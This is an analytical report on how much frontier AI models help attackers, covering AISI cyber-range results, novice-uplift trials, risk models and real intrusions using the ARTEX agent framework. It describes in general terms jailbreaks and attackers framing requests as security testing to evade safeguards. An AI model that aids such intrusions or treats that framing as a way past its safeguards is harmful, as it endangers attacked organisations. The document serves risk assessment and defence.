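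AISI soon tested a later version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had given to its partners. The Decoder reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. On the simple model above, that improvement requires reliability per step to rise only from about 96% to 98%. Chance could also explain much of the difference, since each version had only ten attempts.

The later version of Mythos showed clearer evidence of progress on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which includes operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes in places such as factories and power stations. The earlier version had got stuck in the office part of the network. The later version was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to an AISI post quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI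 tests* (Shah, 2026).

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges, soon after Anthropic's, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. One developer's restrictions on access do little if a competitor sells a model with similar abilities.

These ranges had no defenders, few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. Complete attacks in another test, Irregular's CyScenarioBench, remained hard. Mythos Preview finished 29.2% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5, finished 36.7%, according to scores collected by Epoch AI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark finished none.

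### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The designers didn't plant a route for the model to find, as they had on earlier ranges, so they didn't know in advance that there was a way through.

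On 1 December 2026 AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, although AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions.

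| Range | Model | Complete successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | Not given | Not given |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | Not given | Not given |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | Not given | Not given |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
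| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a test is a different job from passing it, although headlines compared the run's time with the five months of construction. AISI hasn't published a time for human experts on the same network.

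*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a post by AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The models received a goal but no hints about how to reach it. They formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools when existing ones failed. AISI had not seen a model do this on its ranges before.

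On Zero Energy, the models worked out on their own what to try next, which is directly relevant to the NCSC's older forecasts about the middle of an intrusion.

Most of the test's unusual conditions made success easier. The main one was that AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. AISI states this at the top of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The other conditions in the table come from Thesis9 and Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The right-hand column is a rough judgement.

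| Condition | Likely effect, compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Easier |
| Automated protection on each machine, but no people or AI responding to alarms | Easier |
| A setup error let the models reach protected internal systems from the start | Easier |
| One of Windows' built-in protections off, because it worked badly in the simulation | Easier |
| No security updates from September 2026 or later | Easier, though many real networks are also behind |
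| A narrow goal: administrator control of one part of the network | Easier than a complete theft or ransom |
| A small network with no cloud services or real users | Unclear: fewer ways in, but less to search |
| No internet access for the models | Harder |
| No human guidance | Harder |

The setup error mainly limits what can be learned from the test about whether a model can break in from outside. AISI meant the models to start outside the protected systems and work their way in, but a mistake in the network's configuration let them reach those systems directly. They still had no passwords. AISI treats the result as if the attacker already had a foothold, and plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

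Nobody was watching for intrusions, so a model also did not need to hide its activity. A typical run lasted 15 hours, and a security team that noticed strange activity in the third hour could have disconnected the affected machines long before the end. AISI did not test whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access after being discovered or cause real damage.

Even so, AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since better software around the model, a larger budget or a human adviser could improve them. That seems right for the models' general ability, but less obviously so for an attack on a well-run bank, where live defenders might hinder a model more than any of those improvements would help it.

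AI models also succeeded against industrial equipment in a test by the American contractor Booz Allen. They met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory, according to *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026). The models got from a compromised machine at the network's edge to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, and they moved physical equipment. Booz Allen sells cyber defence, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, but AISI's Cooling Tower result makes these findings more credible.

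### American tests and Chinese models

In the United States, CAISI has published comparisons of Chinese and American models, while the NSA's benchmarks for hacking ability are classified. CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, from September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, including hacking puzzles and exploit-building tasks. The gap between the best American model and DeepSeek's best was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

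CAISI also tested the models' safeguards. When its researchers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This probably made little difference to serious attacks at the time, because no model that would comply could run a long intrusion. Those models are now old, and the combination of weak safeguards and greater capability looks more worrying today. A model well behind the frontier can still be as capable as Mythos was in April, which would be enough to attack a small, poorly defended network.

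### Thresholds set by developers

Developers run many of the same tests to decide how tightly to control a model. Several have written frameworks that define levels of dangerous capability and the precautions each level requires.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if it removes existing limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the top level, "Critical", if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against a hardened target.

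GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical". In November the company gave the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol (not the GPT-5.6 Sol that failed on Zero Energy). AISI said its results support the rating, and they fit the criterion about high-level goals quite well. The test network arguably wasn't fully hardened, because it had no active defenders and the models started with too much access. Still, it would be odd to delay precautions until a model had beaten a live security team.

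OpenAI's criteria describe what a model can do, not how skilled its user is. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, included a threshold for models that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks. The February 2025 version replaced it with a threshold for models that cut the cost or resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. The 2024 wording was closer to the question agencies are asking, but a company would have needed trials with amateurs to apply it properly, while costs are easier to estimate from tests of models alone.

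### From cost per run to cost per intrusion

An attacker pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones, so if every attempt costs about the same and has the same chance of working, the average cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy. A typical run cost $168, which gives $168 per intrusion. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so 78% is a reasonable cautious estimate of Astra's true success rate. The lower rows in the table are guesses about real networks, for which nobody has published a success rate.

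| Success rate | Attempts per success | Model cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as observed on Zero Energy | 1 | $168 |
| 78%, a cautious reading of 12 out of 12 | 1.3 | $215 |
| 30% | 3.3 | $560 |
| 5% | 20 | $3,360 |
| 1% | 100 | $16,800 |

Even if the model succeeded in only one of twenty attempts against real companies, many criminals and some teenagers could afford all twenty. Twenty attempts of 15.4 hours each would take almost 13 days one after another, but an attacker could run them against twenty companies at once. The price is also falling quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the task for about 60% less than GPT-6 Astra, which is at most a few months older.

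The calculation uses the median cost because AISI published that figure, but a few very long runs could make the average higher. Failed runs may also cost more than successful ones, since a model that never finds a way in can keep going until the budget runs out. Repeated attempts on the same company aren't independent, because a company that notices a failed attack may fix the weakness, which lowers the chance of success next time. It may also call the police, and the calculation doesn't account for the attacker's risk of arrest.

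### What a novice would still need

The computing for the test, which experts had prepared, cost $168. An unskilled person who wanted to attack a real company in the same way would need several things besides computing.

Novices would need a target and a way to reach it. AISI put the models on a network and gave them a precise goal, and its setup error supplied much of the access an attacker would normally have to gain. That need may be one of the smaller obstacles, because novices can usually find an exposed target. Many small firms also have nobody watching their systems at night, so in that respect Zero Energy is more like them than like a bank.

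Unskilled people would need access to a capable enough model. The strongest models run on their developers' computers, and open-weight models are some months behind. Anyone can use GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI reserves the version that refuses fewer cyber requests for approved security professionals and monitors their use of it.

A novice using the public version would have to get past safeguards that AISI had turned off. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Retrying would probably help an attacker less than the remaining 8.5% suggests, because a run like those on Zero Energy lasts many hours and uses tens of millions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which gives the safeguards many chances to interrupt it. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of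 requests from users it has flagged as high risk, so each attempt may make the next one harder. But OpenAI's figures cover only its own set of jailbreaks, and attackers will invent others. AISI's published results don't include the range with safeguards on, which would be the most useful comparison for this question.

Finally, most attackers want more than access. A criminal who gains administrator control of a research network still has to find data worth selling or make a credible ransom demand, negotiate, collect the payment anonymously, and avoid arrest. A model can advise on some of this, but AISI didn't test it, and police have often caught skilled hackers through mistakes at this stage. This stage is much easier for a hacktivist who only wants to stop a water pump and boast about it.

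## Estimating what a model adds to an unskilled person

Measuring how much a model helps a novice takes an experiment on people, in which some have the model and others don't.

### The ideal experiment

A researcher would recruit several hundred people who had never broken into a computer and ask them all to attack the same practice networks. The researcher would randomly choose who could use the model. If the volunteers chose for themselves, the more motivated and technical people might choose AI, and they would probably have done better anyway. The researcher would record how many people in each group finished, how long they took and what errors they made. Errors matter because a mistake that delays a volunteer by ten minutes could alert a real victim or lead the police to a real attacker.

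If 30% of participants finish a task without the model and 48% finish with it, the uplift is 18 percentage points. Some researchers report a ratio instead, which can look dramatic when the starting rate is low. For example, a rise from 1% to 4% is a fourfold increase but only three percentage points.

The answer also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. The numbers in this table are invented.

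| What novices can use | Share who finish | Uplift from adding the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the practice network | 5% | 45 points |
| A search engine and free hacking tools | 25% | 25 points |
| The same, plus last year's open-weight model | 40% | 10 points |
| The same, plus the new model | 50% | – |

The search engine and free tools are the right baseline for measuring how much AI as a whole has changed crime. A government deciding whether to restrict the new model should add last year's open-weight model to that baseline, because that model can't be withdrawn. In this example, even a perfect restriction would remove only 10 of the 45 points of uplift.

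### The RAND trial

The closest study to this ideal is a randomised trial that RAND, an American research institute, ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the trial, which had 157 participants, including both novices and more technical people. They attempted three attack chains, each a series of tasks that built up to a complete attack. Half could use AI, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

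Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Most of these differences were not statistically significant.

The trial was too small to show whether AI made a difference. If each group had 40 novices, and 30% finished without AI and 48% with it, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift would run from about −3 to +39 percentage points. Detecting a true 18-point effect reliably would take about 110 novices in each group, which is more people than the whole trial had. The speed figures may also understate the gain, because they cover only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker novices to finish slowly, they would have lowered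 the AI group's average speed.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, a mixture of basic skills and the motivation to keep going. If the same happens outside the laboratory, AI may increase the number of people who try hacking more than it improves their chances in the later stages of an attack.

Safeguards also slowed participants. Half of those with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of these needed three or more follow-up messages. People using an altered open-weight model might not have lost time to refusals.

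### How quickly the result dated

Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, which suggested that the trial's results were already out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model run commands on a computer, using two models available in April 2026. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the original trial had eight hours and a chatbot, but mostly failed the harder challenges.

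The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and stepped in only when a process hung. They concluded that anyone able to install the software could now do the same. This is plausible, but they didn't test novices, who might not recognise a hung process or know how to respond to a refusal. One model also used progress another had already made on the target, which saved time and money.

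Models improve during the months it takes to run and analyse a trial. AISI measures this improvement with a "time horizon", the length of the tasks, measured in hours of expert work, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that the time horizon for hacking had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the time horizon would have grown about fourfold between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and RAND's publication of the trial in May 2026.

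Speed is only one reason trials are scarce. Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, so researchers can't have volunteers attack real companies. They have to build realistic targets, which is expensive, and find enough people willing to spend a day attacking them. They also risk teaching those people to hack.

### Lessons from biology

Researchers have run more trials of this kind in biology, where the results depend heavily on the task. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and Mathiowetz (2026) assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI or the internet alone. They registered their plan in advance, so they couldn't choose a more favourable measure after seeing the results. The groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed all the procedures, although the AI group probably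 got somewhat further through the intermediate steps.

Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested models of about the same age. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies. It also lists a trial in which people scored 2.53 times as high with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as without AI, but only 1.70 times as high with the smaller Sonnet 4, so a result from one trial can't be applied to AI in general.

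RAND's novices did not gain a lot from AI, even though hacking is also computer work. This is probably because the study's attack chains were long and most participants had to transfer a chatbot's advice to another program themselves. An agent that runs the commands removes much of that work. In biology, no tool yet does the same for a novice who lacks the manual skill to use a pipette.

### Asking experts instead

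Because there are so few trials, researchers often rely on expert judgement. The broadest example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on specialists from many countries. It found that AI could help at several stages of an attack but "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Models have since completed long sequences on AISI's ranges, so expert reviews can become outdated as quickly as trials.

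Another approach is to break the risk into parts and ask experts to put a number on each. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has used expert estimates to assess the risks of power plants. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has applied the idea to hacking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each uses the same formula:

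**expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × loss per success**

The most detailed example is a ransomware group of about ten people that attacks firms with 75 to 250 employees. The group's members are not low-skilled, but modelling beginners would involve the same steps.

1. **Actors.** Murray and colleagues start with about 700 ransomware "affiliates", who carry out attacks with software rented from its makers. They estimate that 200 are groups of this size, that 80 of those attack firms of this size, and that 32 of the 80 both steal and encrypt data. About 29% of ransomware attackers get in through a software flaw, which leaves roughly ten groups.
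2. **Attempts.** Considering how many attacks ten people could manage gives about 150 a year. Other methods give 350 and 400. They settle on 200.
3. **Chance of success.** The attack has nine steps that might fail, from getting in to encrypting the files. The estimated chance of success at each step, given success at the one before, is between 50% and 90%. Multiplied together, they give 6.4%, or about one attempt in sixteen.
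4. **Loss.** They assume that 30% of victims pay an average ransom of $550,000, which comes to $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery costs another $650,000.

The result is about $104 million a year, or $102 million with Murray and colleagues' rounding. It depends heavily on their assumption that 40% of attackers both steal and encrypt data. Another source they cite found data theft in 96% of ransomware cases, and using that figure would give 22 groups instead of ten and more than double the total.

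To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study. The experts saw a series of benchmark tasks and estimated how each part of the formula would change if criminals had an AI model able to solve them. They worked separately, discussed their disagreements in a workshop, and then revised their answers. This one risk model required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight risk models, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five kinds of security specialist, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

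The table uses the simulated specialists' most likely values for the ransomware group, with the AI available in late 2025. The totals come from simple multiplication.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 1.1 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 1.7 |
| Loss per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | 1.1 |
| Expected harm per year | $104 million | $258 million | 2.5 |

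The total doubles even though no single number in the table does, because small improvements multiply. The estimates are also extremely uncertain. When Murray and colleagues simulated the full range of answers, annual harm with AI ran from about $9 million at the 5th percentile to $1.7 billion at the 95th. Human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, which seems right.

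Their risk models also assume that attackers have got past the AI's safeguards and that defenders don't adapt. Both assumptions push the estimates up. But they leave out amateur attacks on critical infrastructure as unrealistic, even though this is close to the case that worries governments most. The formula also handles this case badly. If no amateurs attack power stations today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero.

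### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

The same formula shows when crowds of beginners matter more than skilled groups. All the numbers below are illustrative.

| | Novices before AI | Novices with AI | Skilled groups before AI | Skilled groups with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Attempts per actor | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of success | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 15% |
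| Loss per success | $50,000 | $50,000 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected harm | $25 million | $100 million | $50 million | $75 million |

Without AI, novices cause half as much harm as the skilled groups. With it, they cause more, although they still fail 98% of the time. Their low starting point leaves more room for improvement. A 0.5% chance of success can rise 200-fold before it reaches 100%, compared with tenfold for a 10% chance. If AI also persuaded another 5,000 people to try, the harm from novices would double to $200 million.

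This works only if there are enough easy victims. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (2026), by the security writer Sanabria, gives the 2016 Uber breach as an example. The two criminals behind it had more than 100,000 working logins to private code repositories, and had not used 99.997% of them when police arrested them. Many of those logins may have led to nothing valuable, but the criminals clearly still had targets left.

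Averages can also hide rare disasters, and counting them might reverse the result. If one in every thousand successes by the skilled groups cost $10 billion, their average loss per success would rise by $10 million. Their expected harm with AI would then be $825 million instead of $75 million, far more than the novices'. A hacktivist who damaged a water system could raise the novices' total in the same way.

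The number of actors is probably the least known term, at least for beginners. Murray and colleagues' baseline range for ransomware groups runs from 1 to 40, while attempts per group range from 75 to 500. Once they add AI, the simulated specialists are less sure about the chance of success than about the number of groups. But trials and cyber ranges can narrow estimates of the chance of success, while they can't count the people who would start attacking if it became easy and who don't yet appear in crime statistics.

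### Who gains most

Researchers disagree about whether AI helps novices most, because it supplies the skill they lack, or experts most, because they know what to ask for and can spot a wrong answer.

The results of RAND's trial lean only slightly towards novices gaining more than technical participants. The technical participants may have gained less on the easiest chain because many could already finish it. In September 2026, Google warned that AI was giving attackers with fewer resources the reach of a state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). But attackers with few resources can still be skilled, so the warning may not apply to unskilled people.

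Arguments that AI matters more in the hands of experts than of unskilled people often start with organisations. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that a shortage of experts has been the main limit on the strategic effects of hacking, and that AI will mainly ease that shortage. If so, the largest consequences may come from states that already have plans and targets but too few specialists to pursue them all.

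Two reports on the same hacking contest disagree about whether AI helps weaker or stronger teams more. The training company Hack The Box ran the three-day contest, which compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. This suggests that weaker teams gained most. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, instead reports a 4.1-fold increase in output for elite teams and weaker results for less skilled ones.

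Much of the conflict probably comes from the choice of measure. The best human teams already solve many of the challenges, so AI can't multiply their solve rate by much, but it can still make them far faster. Teams in the contest also chose whether to use AI, rather than being assigned at random, and a team near the bottom of the table may have consisted of professionals with little time to play.

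AI may also help beginners to produce results without making them much more skilled. CyLab Security Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* (2026), an analysis of students on its training platform, found that newcomers now arrive better prepared than at any time in six years, but that returning students have improved at nearly half the earlier rate since AI tools became widespread. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a small experiment on defensive work, was more encouraging. Its 58 participants detected phishing emails or intrusions with a model's help, and showed signs of having learned something when they later worked alone. However, a criminal who wants only the stolen data has little reason to care about becoming more skilled.

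AI also makes attackers harder to classify. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who investigate misuse at Anthropic, studied 832 accounts and questioned whether technical sophistication is still a good guide to the risk someone poses.

Whether novices or experts gain more from a model probably depends on how hard the target is for the model alone. Suppose a model working alone can break into 70% of small, poorly defended networks. A novice who managed 2% before could get close to 70%, while an expert who already managed 60% has much less to gain. Against a bank with a good security team, the model might fail alone but succeed with an expert who can see why it is stuck, so only the expert would benefit. As models improve, there will be more targets against which the user's skill hardly matters. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Giving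 novices and experts the same agent on such a network would show how much the user's skill still matters there.

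## What investigators have seen in real attacks

Investigators of real attacks start with a break-in and work backwards. They can often establish what software the attacker used, and sometimes which group was responsible, but they seldom find out how skilled the person running the software was. In a laboratory trial, by contrast, the researchers know who had access to an AI model and roughly how much each person knew beforehand.

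### Where the evidence comes from

Most investigations begin with a victim who notices something wrong and calls the police, a national agency or a security company. Specialists then reconstruct the break-in from the victim's logs. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, does this work and helped write Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a guide for defenders published on 30 October. Microsoft has a wider view because it runs cloud services that many victims use and can compare sign-in attempts across thousands of customers.

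Investigators often learn more from an attacker's own server, which they may seize or find open to the internet. The FBI's 13 November alert, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), includes findings from ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, including which AI models the attackers preferred.

AI companies keep records of their customers' requests, so they can sometimes see how much help a person needed.

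| Source | What investigators can learn | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Victims' reports and logs | How the attacker got in, how quickly, and what they took | Who was behind it; victims who never noticed |
| Cloud providers' records | How many organisations an attacker tried | Systems outside that company's cloud |
| Attackers' servers | Tools, models and sometimes the operator's instructions | Attackers who secure their servers properly |
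| AI companies' records | What the user asked for | Anyone using another company's model |

### Anthropic's cases from 2025

The best-known early cases came from the records of the AI company Anthropic. In August 2025 it reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. It also described someone who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have written the essential parts without AI.

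The ransomware seller is still one of the clearest examples of AI making up for missing skill. Anthropic could judge this because it had the seller's requests, which showed what the person failed to do alone. The seller's customers may have known even less, but they bought a finished tool.

In November 2025 Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions.

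Guru and colleagues, in their later study of misuse, gave this campaign the maximum risk score of 100. They found that the techniques people asked for distinguished the most dangerous users from the rest, but they expect this to become less useful as more attackers ask for the same techniques. They think the most dangerous attackers will increasingly differ in the software they build around a model so that it can move from one stage of an attack to the next without their help. Attackers needed considerable skill to build such software in 2025, but by the following summer anyone could download it.

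### ARTEX and its spread

ARTEX is a penetration-testing framework that a developer using the name Autumn-27 published on the code-sharing site GitHub in summer 2026. The FBI dates the release to July, as does *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), an analysis by Cisco's security research arm, Talos. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) dates it to August and reports that the developer is a Chinese cybersecurity engineer.

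The operator gives ARTEX a target and a goal in ordinary language, and has relatively little to do after that. According to Cisco Talos, one AI agent divides the goal into tasks, other agents carry them out with security tools, and the framework keeps a shared record of what they find. Cisco Talos also describes a similarly convenient framework that an operator can install with a single script and control entirely from a messaging app.

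ARTEX has no model of its own, so the operator has to connect one. It works with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but the FBI found that attackers mostly used Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. These models were capable enough and fairly cheap, and they had no visible safeguards when the operator presented the work as security testing. The attackers therefore didn't need the strongest model, at least for the targets they chose.

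Criminals or spies were using the framework by August, within weeks of its release. The developer said it was for authorised testing and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. After reports of abuse, the developer removed the original from GitHub on 8 October, but other people already had copies. The FBI reported that modified, localised and archived versions were still circulating, along with a paid edition called ARTEX PRO.

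Researchers have tried to measure the spread by searching the internet for ARTEX consoles, the control panels used to run the framework. By early November they had found more than 1,600. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Hacker News, reports 8,427 between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer removed the original. The totals probably differ because the first covers consoles visible at about the same time and the second covers all those seen over almost six months.

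The larger count works out to roughly 160 new consoles per day after the removal, compared with about ten per day before it. The removal clearly didn't stop people from getting ARTEX. But the figures can't show whether it slowed the spread, because over the same period news reports and official warnings gave both criminals and defenders a reason to look for the framework.

ThreatRoundup also notes that some consoles belong to researchers and to red teams, professionals who test an organisation's defences by attacking it with permission. A security team that read the FBI's alert might well have installed ARTEX to see how it behaved. One person can also run several consoles, or be counted twice after moving one to a new address. But these searches miss consoles behind a firewall, and the FBI thinks the true total is likely much higher. Careful attackers are also more likely to hide their consoles,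 so beginners may be overrepresented among the ones that searches find.

### The attacks

Public information is more detailed for some cases than for others. The table draws on the FBI, Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026), Martin and ThreatRoundup. The Swiss cases involved AI agents, but not necessarily ARTEX.

| Target | Attacker | Reported result |
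|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial institutions | Financially motivated, no group named | Theft of personal data on about 67,000 people |
| ConnectWise and its customers, October | Storm-0940, aligned with the Chinese state | Attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 customers |
| Financial companies, from October | Storm-3358, financially motivated | Not given |
| More than 200 organisations, October | Vapor Panda, CrowdStrike's name for the group | Not given |
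| European Commission, October | Not given | A compromise, reportedly using ARTEX |
| Swiss organisations | Not given | Five confirmed attacks |

Some of these rows may overlap. Security companies give hacking groups their own names, and outsiders often can't tell whether two companies are describing the same campaign.

The most detailed case involves ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers, including a cloud backup service. In October, attackers took control of digital identities used by ConnectWise's cloud applications and tried them on customers' Microsoft 365 systems. Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940 in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026).

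*Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Microsoft's figures of more than 2,250 tenants (separate customer environments) and 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, which is fast enough to try every tenant once in under a minute. That speed is weak evidence of what AI adds, because ordinary scripts could make sign-in attempts that fast long before language models existed.

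The number of victims was also smaller than early accounts implied. The FBI first wrote that the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants, and the press repeated this. *FBI warning* (2026), the text of the alert as reprinted by the Kansas news site Salina Post on 19 November, states instead that the compromise "resulted in attempted sign-ins", which may not have succeeded. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that most of the group's targeting failed.

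The speed of the successful intrusions is more impressive. In several cases, Storm-0940 went from first targeting an organisation to holding privileged access in under three hours. On AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours. The goals were different, but the most likely reason for the gap is that Storm-0940's victims were much easier targets than a network that experts had spent months securing. The group was also attacking hundreds of organisations, and people report the fastest cases.

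Storm-0940 was an experienced group that had been stealing data since 2021. IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026), a news summary of Microsoft's findings, reports that the group kept its familiar methods and worked faster.

The South Korean attacks may be more relevant to the risk from low-skilled attackers, because the attackers wanted money and the FBI didn't link them to a state. Their motive is little evidence of how skilled they were, though, since some of the world's most capable hackers are criminals. Greig writes that attacks on financial institutions caused national scandals in both South Korea and Japan.

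Greig also reports that an Amazon investigation found several China-linked groups using ARTEX. One operation stole credentials for AI services and used them to pay for the agents that searched for more credentials. Amazon concluded that frameworks like ARTEX let smaller groups run several intrusion campaigns at once, on a scale they couldn't manage before. This conclusion, like Google's warning in September, is about small groups, which may or may not be unskilled.

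The FBI's record of what the agents did after breaking in is relevant to the NCSC's 2024 forecast about moving through a network. In the cases behind the alert, agents gained administrator permissions and listed more than 110,000 entries in directories of accounts and machines. They also tried to reach the servers that control a network's accounts, but security software blocked them. Software can evidently now do some of the work that used to stop beginners, although nobody has shown that a beginner ran it in these cases.

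### What the agencies have announced

The FBI's alert attracted little notice at first. It came out on a Friday, as a series of outages hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several banks. A post from the bureau's Dallas office then drew more than five million views, according to *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026), and many people assumed the alert and the outages were connected. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) reported that an FBI official said they didn't appear to be. The bureau said it wanted Americans to protect themselves against people using "familiar techniques at machine speed".

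On 24 November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in a post called *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of these attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attacker a foothold from which a person or an agent could continue. The NCSC identified ARTEX as the main framework at the time, but named five others and expected the tools to keep changing.

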